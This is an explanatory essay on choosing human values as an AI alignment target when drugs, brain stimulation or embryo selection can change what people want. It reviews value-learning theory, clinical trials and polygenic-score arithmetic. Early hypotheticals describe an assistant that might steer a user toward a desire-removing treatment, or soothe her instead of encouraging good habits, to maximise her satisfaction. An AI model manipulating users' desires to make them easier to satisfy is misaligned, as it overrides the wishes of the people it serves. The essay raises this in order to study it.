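# Human values as an alignment target when human desires and reasoning can be enhanced

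## What does it mean to align an AI with human values, and where does enhancement come in?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or as their values require. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Much of the work since then has treated those desires as fixed, so the machine only has to discover and serve them. Human enhancement challenges that assumption. Enhancement is an intervention on the body or brain meant to raise a capacity or improve a disposition beyond the treatment of disease, whether or not the result is better. Drugs and brain stimulation can affect motivation and thinking in adults, and genetic selection or editing might affect both from before birth. If an AI's aim depends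 on what people want and how they judge, other people, or the AI itself, can change that aim by changing those desires and judgments.

An AI assistant might work for a woman who wants to be ambitious. She admires people who strive and judges her weeks by how hard she has worked, but she is unhappy because she keeps falling short. The assistant runs her calendar, advises her on her health and can book appointments. A safe treatment would remove her wish for ambition and leave her content. She would refuse it today because she doesn't want a contented life without ambition, but a month after the treatment she would be glad of it and would refuse to go back. The assistant could help her strive, which would serve the wishes she has now, or steer her towards the clinic, which would leave it with a user whose wishes it can satisfy completely. Should it serve her current wishes or the ones she would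 have after the treatment?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses two cases closely related to this one. In the first, Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to disregard that and order her fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then end up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self. In the second, Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he will be averse to it. The paper builds a formal model of changing preferences around the question of whose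 evaluation has authority in such cases.

### The target, and how an AI finds it

An alignment target is what an AI should aim at, as distinct from the method used to make it aim there. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use the term more strictly, for a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective function, the numerical measure that training is meant to increase. A target can also start as prose. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them.

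Other targets come from value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings and speech, and acts on what it infers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguably still the most common approach, people compare possible answers from a model. The developer trains a second model to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score, then trains the first model towards answers that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make people's observed behaviour sensible.

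Either way the learner needs some assumption about how evidence relates to value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual one, which makes the probability that a person picks option c depend on how good the option is for that person:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U measures how much the person values an outcome, E[U(c)] is the value the person can expect from choosing c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. The learner infers U from the choices it observes. However, choices alone do not determine U, because a clumsy pursuit of one thing can look just like a competent pursuit of another. Most methods also assume that U stays the same while the learner gathers evidence, which does little harm over a short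 conversation but is a serious assumption for an assistant that serves someone for years.

### Current, informed and extrapolated wishes

Even an AI with perfect evidence about a person would need to know which of her wishes to look for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Several of these follow what the person wants, but they differ in how far they depart from what she wants now.

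Following current wishes means going by what a person says, intends or does today. The ambitious woman's assistant would help her strive. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the standard reason for caution, which is that people click on things that neither benefit them nor reflect their values. Gabriel adds a worry from the economist Amartya Sen that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less than they are entitled to. The treated woman's contentment looks similar, though it came from a clinic rather than from hardship. Current wishes can also conflict with each other. The woman wants to rest this evening, but she also wants to be a person who wouldn't. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, with no obvious answer as to which layer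 should prevail.

Informed wishes are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about means. An assistant that follows them would correct her if, for example, she refused the treatment only because she wrongly believed that it damages memory. But on David Hume's view, which Gabriel cites, full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end. The woman could know everything about the treatment and still refuse it, and her treated self could know just as much and still be glad she had it. Other philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Parfit, hold that reason also bears on which ends are worth having. If they are right, either the woman or her treated self may be mistaken. But they disagree about what reason requires, so the assistant would need a contested theory to determine which one is.

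Extrapolation goes further. It means working out what people would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more thought. These conditions may also include changes in character. The best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on the extrapolated wishes that humanity shares. Yudkowsky speaks of the "distance" of an extrapolation, which is short if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it and long if she would find it incomprehensible.

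Gabriel's remaining candidates depend less on what a person wishes for. An AI that served the woman's interests would try to do what is good for her, including for her health, relationships and autonomy, and one that served values would try to do what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that.

### A fact learned and a desire altered

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky describes the problem with simply giving him box A in several ways. Fred would be happier on opening box B. He will predictably regret choosing A and would be satisfied with B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

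Those descriptions all agree about Fred, but they disagree about the ambitious woman. The treatment would make her happier, and she would predictably look back on it with satisfaction. Yet her present wish is not a mistaken guess about what would make her content, and there may be no missing fact that would lead her to choose the treatment if she knew it. When Fred learns where the diamond is, he still judges both boxes by the same desire for it. The treatment replaces the desire by which the woman judges. Her later satisfaction is sincere, but it only shows how she judges the result by her new desire, not whether the old one was mistaken. Fred would change his request if he were told where the diamond is, whereas the woman could fully believe that she will be glad afterwards and still refuse the treatment.

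Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make much the same distinction. When preferences change because someone has learned or reasoned, an AI can try to work out the better-informed preference and follow that. But preferences that change through drift, personal transformation or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment are in no sense more informed or rational than the old ones. Ordinary persuasion can count as learning. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which brief dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Those people could check and dispute what they heard, which they could not do with the effect of a drug.

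The line is not perfectly sharp. People who discover that they enjoy something may come to value it for its own sake, in which case a fact about their own experience has changed a desire. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would regard predictable regret afterward much as they regard Fred's regret over the box. But the Fred in his example wants to kill someone out of hatred and already believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, so he already has a wish that favors the change. The analogy is weaker for the ambitious woman, because her present wish is to be ambitious.

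### What "human values" covers

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants one that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy expresses a value, because the person cherishes intimacy beyond this particular choice.

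Such criteria have several origins. Some rest on inherited dispositions, such as hunger, attachment to one's children and the social emotions. Gabriel quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who describes morality as a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals gain from cooperation. Culture and circumstance shape other criteria. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links scarcity in a person's formative years to valuing conformity and security, and stability to placing more value on autonomy and self-expression. People also revise their values by reflection, and sometimes try to acquire new ones, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. One person's values can have all these origins. Hunger is inherited, a taste for a particular cuisine comes from upbringing, and a decision to stop eating meat may come from an argument.

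Parents, teachers, churches and governments have always tried to change people's values, but mainly through culture and reflection. Enhancement could directly change inherited dispositions and the capacity for reflection itself. Alignment could then no longer safely rely on unmodified human nature as the part of its target that stays fixed while culture changes.

### Three roles for enhancement

Enhancement can change the people whose values are the target. It could do this to a whole population, as it did to the ambitious woman. If millions of people took a drug that made them more patient, an AI learning from their choices would give more weight to the distant future. Its designers would have to decide whether to treat that shift as real information about human values or as a distortion of the evidence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this problem for feedback that unmedicated people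 give to AI systems. Some shifts in moral preference are legitimate and an AI should take account of them, but it might do better to ignore others. Reweighting the data suits a legitimate change and noise-tolerant training suits random wavering, so designers need to know what caused a shift before they can choose between them.

Enhancement can also be hypothetical, as when the target is defined as "what we would want if we were wiser". The AI then models improved versions of people and works out what they would choose, without enhancing anyone. Yudkowsky's proposal does this in part, since he lets "thought faster" include thinking with more neurons. No one can interview the improved people, so the answer depends on how the designers, or the AI, describe the improvement.

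Enhancement can also change the people who choose the target. At present these are mostly company staff and the raters they pay, with an occasional sample of the public. Klingefjord and colleagues ran a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed the participants about what mattered in each situation, and they then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. Of the participants, 89 per cent thought the final result fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Giving such a panel better memory or stronger sympathies could change the target even if nobody else was enhanced. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which he imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and has to say what the code of a friendly one should look like. Fred would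 need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and would perhaps have to become smarter. The AI he wrote would probably depend on how he developed along the way.

A person can accept enhancement in one of these roles and reject it in another. Someone may think that the wishes of hypothetical, wiser people make a good standard and still oppose giving real people enhancement drugs. Someone else may want the target chosen by a panel enhanced to reason as well as possible, but want that panel to choose the values of the unenhanced public.

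### Desires and reasoning, adults and embryos

Motivational enhancement changes what a person desires or how strongly she desires it, while cognitive enhancement changes how well she learns, remembers, reasons or judges. Moral enhancement aims at better motives or better moral judgement, and can be of either kind. In the formula above, a motivational change alters U, while a cognitive change raises β or makes the person's expectations more accurate. Different combinations of values and skill can produce the same choices, so a learner that observes only choices may mistake one kind of enhancement for the other. The two kinds are also less distinct than they appear in the formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to models of this kind on the grounds that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a person who reasons better may come to want different things even though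 nobody has altered her desires directly.

The timing of an enhancement also matters. An adult, like the ambitious woman, can read about the treatment and refuse it, and an assistant that has worked for her for years has evidence of what she wanted beforehand. Selecting or editing an embryo leaves no earlier self to consult. A woman who lacks ambition because her parents chose an embryo on that basis may never have wanted it, and an AI that learned her values would find no sign of a change in her. It would instead find that her generation's values differ from the previous generation's, and the conflict between earlier and later wishes would be between parents and children rather than within one life.

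## How far can drugs and brain stimulation change what people want?

No treatment can yet safely remove one desire and leave the rest of a person unchanged. Doctors do prescribe drugs that weaken hunger or the craving for alcohol, and drugs for Parkinson's disease lead some patients to gamble. Some patients with electrodes implanted in their brains become apathetic or preoccupied with sex. Researchers have also studied whether antidepressants change moral judgement and whether psychedelics change beliefs.

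A drug might weaken a drinker's urge to drink. It might instead change how he ranks his goals, so that his health matters more to him than his evenings in the bar. Or it might change what he judges to be right, so that he comes to think it wrong to drink in front of his children. One of these can change without the others. For example, someone who craves cigarettes less may value her health exactly as much as before. Most clinical studies measure urges and behaviour much more closely than goals or principles.

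### Hunger and the craving for alcohol

The best evidence comes from drugs for obesity and diabetes that imitate glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1), a hormone made in the gut and in brain areas involved in reward and addiction. Semaglutide is the best known of these drugs. Tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone.

Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, randomly assigned 114 adults to six weeks of tirzepatide, a placebo or an older GLP-1 drug. At the start, participants ate roughly 900 to 1,000 kilocalories at a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked. After three weeks, the tirzepatide group had cut its lunch by about 525 kilocalories more than the placebo group. The tirzepatide group's cravings for sweets, starches, fatty food and fast food fell, but cravings for fruit and vegetables did not. They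 also felt less drawn to food near them. Their scores for deliberate restraint rose a little, but not significantly more than in the placebo group. They therefore seem to have eaten less because they wanted less, not because they had become better at refusing food. However, only 37 people took tirzepatide, so the trial could have missed a modest gain in restraint. Some of the researchers work for Eli Lilly, which makes the drug.

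The work on alcohol began when patients taking GLP-1 drugs for their weight or diabetes reported that they had lost interest in drinking (Singh and Das, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, 2026). Three placebo-controlled trials have since tested semaglutide in people with alcohol use disorder. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues recruited people who were not trying to cut down (*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2025). Klausen, Justesen and colleagues recruited people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking (*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, 2026). Joseph Schacht and colleagues in Colorado tested tablets instead of injections (described in AJMC, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?*, 2026).

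| Trial | Participants | Length | Craving, compared with placebo | Drinking, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendershot and colleagues | 48, not seeking treatment | 9 weeks, low dose | Fell further (standardised effect −0.39) | Fewer drinks on drinking days; no significant change in average drinks per day |
| Klausen and colleagues | 108, seeking treatment | 26 weeks, full dose, with therapy | Fell 3.1 points further on a 30-point scale | Share of heavy drinking days fell 13.7 percentage points further |
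| Schacht and colleagues, as told by AJMC | 50, seeking treatment | 8 weeks, tablets | Everyday craving fell further; craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory did not | Fewer heavy drinking days; no significant change in average drinks per day |

The participants in Copenhagen began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30, so the extra improvement on semaglutide was roughly four days a month. The drug did not cause all of the improvement in the semaglutide group. Everyone in the trial could attend up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and craving in the placebo group fell by 6.1 points, two-thirds of the 9.2-point fall on semaglutide. Klausen and colleagues also measured phosphatidylethanol, a blood marker of recent drinking. It fell in the semaglutide group but stayed level in the placebo group, even though people on placebo reported drinking far less than before.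 This is evidence that the drug had a real effect, and it also suggests that some people on placebo may have overstated their progress.

Many participants could probably guess which treatment they were getting. In Copenhagen, they wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones during the injection so that the click of the semaglutide pen would not reveal it. But 57 per cent of people on semaglutide had nausea, against 7 per cent on placebo, and five people dropped out of the placebo group after getting semaglutide elsewhere. In the Colorado trial, people on placebo guessed their group correctly more often than people on the drug. Someone who believes she is on semaglutide may report less craving and may drink less because she expects to, so even a blood test cannot fully rule out the effect of expectation.

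The drugs in these trials mainly changed people's urge to drink, which is not the same as a decision to put sobriety above other goals. Hendershot and colleagues brought participants into a laboratory, offered them their favourite drink and paid them to delay the first sip for up to 50 minutes. People on semaglutide did not wait any longer than people on placebo, and they were no more likely to refuse the drink altogether. Once they started, they drank less, although only 25 participants supplied complete data for this comparison. Over the nine weeks, they drank on about as many days as the placebo group but had fewer drinks each time. Singh and Das compare the drugs to a brake on escalation.

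Nobody knows how long the change lasts after people stop taking the drug. Klausen and colleagues collected no drinking data after week 26, and Singh and Das point out that no randomised trial has shown a lasting benefit for drinkers who stop treatment. Some participants in Copenhagen hardly responded, even at the full dose.

### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Drugs called dopamine agonists relieve the symptoms by activating the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

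Estimates of how many people with Parkinson's develop impulse control disorders depend on what researchers count. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a guideline of the German Society of Neurology, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people with Parkinson's in which 14 per cent had one. It also cites a French study in which 46 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, used patients' own reports, a looser measure than a diagnosis. About 45 per cent reported at least one compulsive behaviour. Shopping (15.1 per cent) was more common than gambling (4.2 per cent).

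Pathological gambling affects only a small minority of people with Parkinson's. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the figure at between 1.7 and 6.1 per cent, compared with a lifetime figure of 0.9 to 2.5 per cent in the general public. The behaviour is especially surprising in this group because clinicians generally describe people with Parkinson's as cautious, punctual and inflexible, with little appetite for novelty. Those who do start gambling are more likely to have developed the disease young, to be depressed or relatively impulsive, or to have a personal or family history of addiction.

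None of these figures comes from a randomised trial, and the disease itself might contribute to the behaviours. But in the PRISM survey, patients on dopamine agonists reported every behaviour more often than patients who had never taken the drugs, and most of them more often than patients who had stopped. Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues (2014) explain in *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* that changing the dopamine treatment is a standard response to compulsive gambling. Former users should therefore include many people who stopped because they had a problem. If the behaviour usually outlasted the drug, they would report more of it than current users. They report less of most behaviours, which suggests that the urge often fades after patients stop taking the drug.

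### A lost craving and a new taste for betting

The German guideline defines an impulse control disorder as a failure to resist an impulse that harms the patient or others. This definition suggests that the patient would rather resist. For example, his urge to gamble has grown, but he may still care more about his savings and his family. A patient who no longer wants to resist is harder to help, because he will say that nothing is wrong.

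An invented patient enters a trial like the one in Copenhagen because she wants to drink less and keeps failing. After some months on semaglutide, she seldom thinks about wine, and she is glad. A second invented patient, a retired bookkeeper with Parkinson's, has always thought betting a waste of money. On a dopamine agonist, he begins to bet every day. When his daughter objects, he tells her that he has been timid all his life and has finally learned to enjoy himself. His doctor lowers the dose, and a few weeks later he is appalled at what he has done and asks his daughter to take charge of his bank account.

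Both patients sincerely approve of the change while they are on their drugs, so an assistant that asked them only then would get the same answer from both. To distinguish the two cases, it would have to compare that answer with what they thought at other times. The woman wanted to lose her craving before the first injection, and she would probably want to lose it again if it returned after the last one. Her drug weakened an urge that already conflicted with her goals. The bookkeeper approved of gambling only while he was taking the agonist, which seems to have changed his ranking of goals along with his urges. An assistant that had learned his preferences from his spending in those months might have placed bets for him.

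The wishes the bookkeeper has without the drug may not be his real ones. Parkinson's had already reduced his dopamine, so his unmedicated state is not neutral either, and some of his lifelong caution may have been an early effect of the disease. His case looks clear partly because he loses so much money. If the agonist had made him take up painting with the same intensity, and he had lost interest when the dose came down, his family might well have thought the drug had done him good.

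The drinker's case also depends on her history. Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone who was trying to drink less, so a participant in their trial could lose some of her craving without having wished to. If she then said she was pleased, her approval would have begun with the drug, as the bookkeeper's did. She would resemble the ambitious woman, except that the drinker never had to give up anything she admired in herself. The trials don't show how many people are in her position. Klausen and colleagues recorded craving, drinking, health and quality of life, but their listed outcomes don't include whether participants were glad to want alcohol less. Whether such approval makes a change legitimate depends on more than when the approval began.

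### Electrodes and personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in a chosen part of the brain and a device sends current through them. Doctors use it mainly for the movement symptoms of Parkinson's, and they have also tried it for psychiatric conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) reports that some patients with Parkinson's have developed hypersexuality after the operation, while others have reported more apathy. Because these changes run in opposite directions, they give little reason to think that surgeons could change a patient's desires in a particular way.

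Researchers dispute how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the literature and found many ethics papers that warned of changes to personality, identity or autonomy, but few that demonstrated any. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes after stimulation, and that Gilbert and colleagues judged only 8 of those 21 to provide significant evidence. These figures show how little data the ethical debate had to draw on, but because they count papers, they don't show what proportion of patients change.

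Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, define personality broadly, as characteristic and fairly stable patterns of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire. They list the lack of randomised trials among the general weaknesses of the research. But Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, reply to Gilbert that the study designs he calls for may be unable to show whether stimulation directly causes a change. For example, a man who can move freely again after years of stiffness may go out more, argue more with his wife and want a different life. He may also be taking less dopamine medication than before the operation. A trial could show that patients like him changed more than patients without stimulation, but not whether the current had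 acted on their desires or had only given them new opportunities.

In psychiatric patients, a change in personality can be part of the purpose of treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change that counts as a side effect in someone with a movement disorder may be integral to recovery from OCD, because patients whose obsessive thoughts recede can act more in keeping with their own desires. On this account, they resemble the woman who lost her craving for wine, since the treatment removes an obstacle to goals they already had. The account is hard to test. *Becoming more oneself?*, which reports the experiences of 18 patients with OCD, discusses how difficult it is to define personality change in people with psychiatric disorders. A patient who has had obsessions since childhood may have no earlier self to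 compare with the new one.

### Serotonin and the wish not to harm

A few experiments have tested whether a drug can affect moral judgement, and not only appetites such as craving or the urge to gamble. The best known use selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), common antidepressants that increase the action of the chemical messenger serotonin. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a dose of the SSRI citalopram and asked them about moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. The drug made them more averse to harming people directly.

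The citalopram result is easy to overinterpret. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on a flight while other passengers stayed in their seats, would have acted if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* answers that the citalopram experiment involved hypothetical harm to innocent people, often in cases with no commonly agreed solution. Schuringa did not face that kind of dilemma. The other passengers stayed seated because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to tackle the terrorist.

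*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), a later experiment, replaced the imagined cases with choices about inflicting pain, on oneself or someone else, in exchange for money. Crockett's group had already found that most people are more averse to hurting others than to hurting themselves. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, a review, reports that an SSRI increased aversion to harm in the experiment, while levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that the body converts into dopamine, reduced altruism. The review also describes experiments in which volunteers rejected more offers in the ultimatum game after researchers lowered their serotonin. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The results are consistent with each other, but Crockett was an author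 of most of these studies, so they carry less weight than independent replications would.

Even if citalopram does make people less willing to harm one person to save others, it may not change what they think is right. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes the hypothesis that serotonin links the expectation of a bad outcome to the tendency to hold back. People normally hesitate when they expect something unpleasant, and modestly lowering their serotonin abolishes this hesitation. A volunteer on citalopram might therefore refuse to harm an innocent person because the thought of doing it feels worse than usual, while her view of what she owes to the people she could save stays the same. To find out, researchers would have to ask for her reasons, include cases in which someone else does the harm, and test her again weeks later. The SSRI experiments used single doses, so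 they cannot show whether a person's moral outlook shifts over months of treatment, which is how patients take these drugs.

### Psychedelics and belief

Psychedelics such as psilocybin seem more likely to produce a lasting change of outlook, because people often come away convinced that they have learned something important. Psilocybin may also affect urges. In an earlier trial of psilocybin with psychotherapy for alcohol use disorder, which Klausen and colleagues used to set the size of their semaglutide trial, heavy drinking days fell by 47 percentage points on psilocybin and by 25 on placebo. That gap is larger than the one in the semaglutide trial, but the placebo comparison is much weaker, because participants and their therapists can usually tell within an hour who has taken a full dose of a psychedelic. Hope in the psilocybin group and disappointment in the placebo group may account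 for part of the difference.

Blinding matters even more when the outcome is a belief. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) reported two studies in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*. One followed people online and the other was part of a placebo-controlled clinical trial, according to *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*. After taking psychedelics, people moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* adds that they moved towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, and towards fatalism. It also reports that an earlier study by Nayak and colleagues found an increase in a range of non-physicalist beliefs after a single psychedelic experience, but that their more recent longitudinal study found little or no change.

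Study design may explain part of the disagreement. Studies that survey people only once, after the experience, rely on their memory of what they used to believe, and people who have had a powerful experience may exaggerate how ordinary their earlier views were. People who seek out psychedelics may also already be more open to such ideas. A longitudinal study that records beliefs beforehand avoids the memory problem, which is a reason to give Nayak's later result more weight. That result does not refute Timmermann and colleagues, whose studies were also longitudinal.

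The studies measured metaphysical beliefs, which are not values. A woman who comes to think that trees have minds may or may not conclude that cutting them down is wrong. She also has no argument to check, unlike the people who discussed conspiracy theories with an AI, and she may be unable to tell whether she discovered something about trees or only felt that she had.

### Reliable, precise and lasting change

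The evidence that drugs can change what people want is strongest for urges. Three placebo-controlled trials by different groups found that semaglutide reduced everyday craving, and surveys consistently link dopamine agonists with compulsive behaviour. These effects are imprecise. People who took GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide for their weight also lost interest in alcohol. Some patients who take dopamine agonists for stiffness and tremor start to gamble compulsively, others start to shop compulsively, and many do neither. A doctor can expect semaglutide to reduce craving on average, but cannot choose which of a patient's other desires will change with it.

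The evidence that drugs or brain stimulation can change someone's moral outlook in a lasting and precise way is much weaker. It comes from single-dose studies, hypothetical dilemmas, conflicting studies of belief, and a small literature on brain stimulation in which researchers dispute even how often personality changes occur. None of this work shows that a drug or an electrode can give someone a chosen moral view that persists after the treatment ends. For now, an AI that learns from people's choices is much more likely to encounter users whose medication has changed their appetites than their moral principles.

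## How far could genetic selection and editing change desires and reasoning?

Parents who choose among embryos can expect only a small average gain in their child's intelligence, and probably an even smaller change in temperament. Editing many genes at once could in theory go much further, but nobody can yet do it safely. A genetic difference present at conception lasts for life, and the child may pass it on, whereas the effect of a dopamine agonist often fades when the patient stops taking it.

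### From thousands of variants to one number

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and nearly all of them have tiny effects. The same is true of height and, as far as anyone can tell, of traits such as ambition or patience. Researchers find these variants through genome-wide association studies. They collect DNA from hundreds of thousands of people and measure the trait in each person. Then they check, at a very large number of places in the genome, whether people with one version of the DNA (an allele) tend to have more of the trait than people with another.

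A polygenic score adds these associations together to predict the trait. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, define it as a count of the relevant alleles in someone's genome, each weighted by how strongly it goes with the trait:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

x is the number of copies of an allele that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and w is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers test the score on people who were not in the original study. They usually measure its success by R², the share of the differences between people that the score predicts.

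Height shows how small genetic effects add up. A common variant typically changes height by about a millimetre or less (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025, *Heritable polygenic editing*). But people one standard deviation apart on a score built from about 12,000 places in the genome differ in height by around 4 centimetres on average.

Before embryos can be scored, a clinic creates several by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and takes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA, a company calculates the scores, and the parents decide which embryo to implant. Selection doesn't alter the embryos, so the parents can only choose among the combinations of their own genes that chance produced.

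### The expected gain from the top-scoring embryo

If a couple has n embryos and implants the one with the highest score, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random, in standard deviations of the trait, is:

gain = E(n) × √(R²/2)

E(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is divided by two because about half of the variation in a score lies between families. A couple choosing among sibling embryos can select only on the other half, which comes from the random mixture of parental genes in each embryo.

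With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10 per cent of the differences in intelligence, the gain is 1.54 × √0.05, or about 0.34 standard deviations. This is about 5 IQ points, since IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. Selecting for ambition would have a much smaller effect. If a score predicted 1 per cent of the differences in ambition, an illustrative value for a personality trait, the gain would be about 0.11 standard deviations, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

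| Share of differences the score predicts | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.18 SD |
| 5% | 0.18 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.40 SD |
| 10% | 0.26 SD | 0.34 SD | 0.56 SD |
| 19% | 0.36 SD | 0.47 SD | 0.77 SD |

Better polygenic scores help more than extra embryos do. Selecting from a hundred embryos, far more than any couple could produce, would give only about 1.6 times the gain of selecting from ten.

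Karavani and colleagues make the same assumption about siblings and derive a slightly simpler approximation, 0.77 × R × √(log n), which gives a result about 7 per cent higher for ten embryos. They also checked the theory by simulating embryos from real genomes. Their genetic score for IQ predicted 4.3 per cent of the differences between people. For a score of that accuracy, the earlier formula gives a gain of 3.4 points from ten embryos and 2.6 from five, while the simulations gave about 3 and 2.5.

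These are averages, and individual children would vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents choosing among ten embryos with a score that predicts 15 per cent of the differences in IQ. Even on generous assumptions about what the parents' own IQs add to the prediction, the child's IQ would have a 95 per cent chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. They also studied height in 28 large families with grown children, treating the siblings as if they had been embryos in one IVF cycle. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the siblings' average in five.

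### Why most couples would gain less

A score that works well among strangers usually works less well among siblings, perhaps because some of its accuracy comes from reflecting social circumstances. For example, parents who carry variants associated with more schooling may also have many books at home. Their children inherit some of the variants and grow up with the books, so the score predicts their education partly through the home. That doesn't help the parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore treats tests on pairs of siblings as especially important for companies that sell these scores. If a score's correlation with IQ were a fifth weaker among siblings than among strangers, the 5-point gain would fall to about 4.

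Couples also tend to have few embryos to choose from. An IVF cycle typically yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five, according to Karavani and colleagues. About 35 per cent of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when she is 35, and about 60 per cent do when she is 40. If the embryo with the best score fails to implant, the parents have to settle for the next best.

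Parents rarely care about only one trait. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits that they can predict equally well, they gain half as much in each as they would by selecting for it alone. They gain even less if embryos that score higher on one trait tend to score lower on another. Most polygenic scores also come from studies of people of European descent and predict less accurately for everyone else, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* points out.

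The prediction must also hold for decades. An embryo chosen in 2026 will be an adult in the 2040s, and the effects of genetic variants can depend on the environment. This matters more for desires than for height. For example, a variant associated with risk-taking among people who grew up in the 1950s might affect their smoking, but it might have a quite different effect in a generation that hardly smokes.

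### Scores for intelligence and temperament

Intelligence is the psychological trait that companies have worked on most. Genetic scores available in 2019 predicted about 5 per cent of the differences in intelligence test results, and later academic scores have reached about 10 per cent. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, claims much more for its Vitruvian model, announced in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos, or about 7 points between the best and the average.

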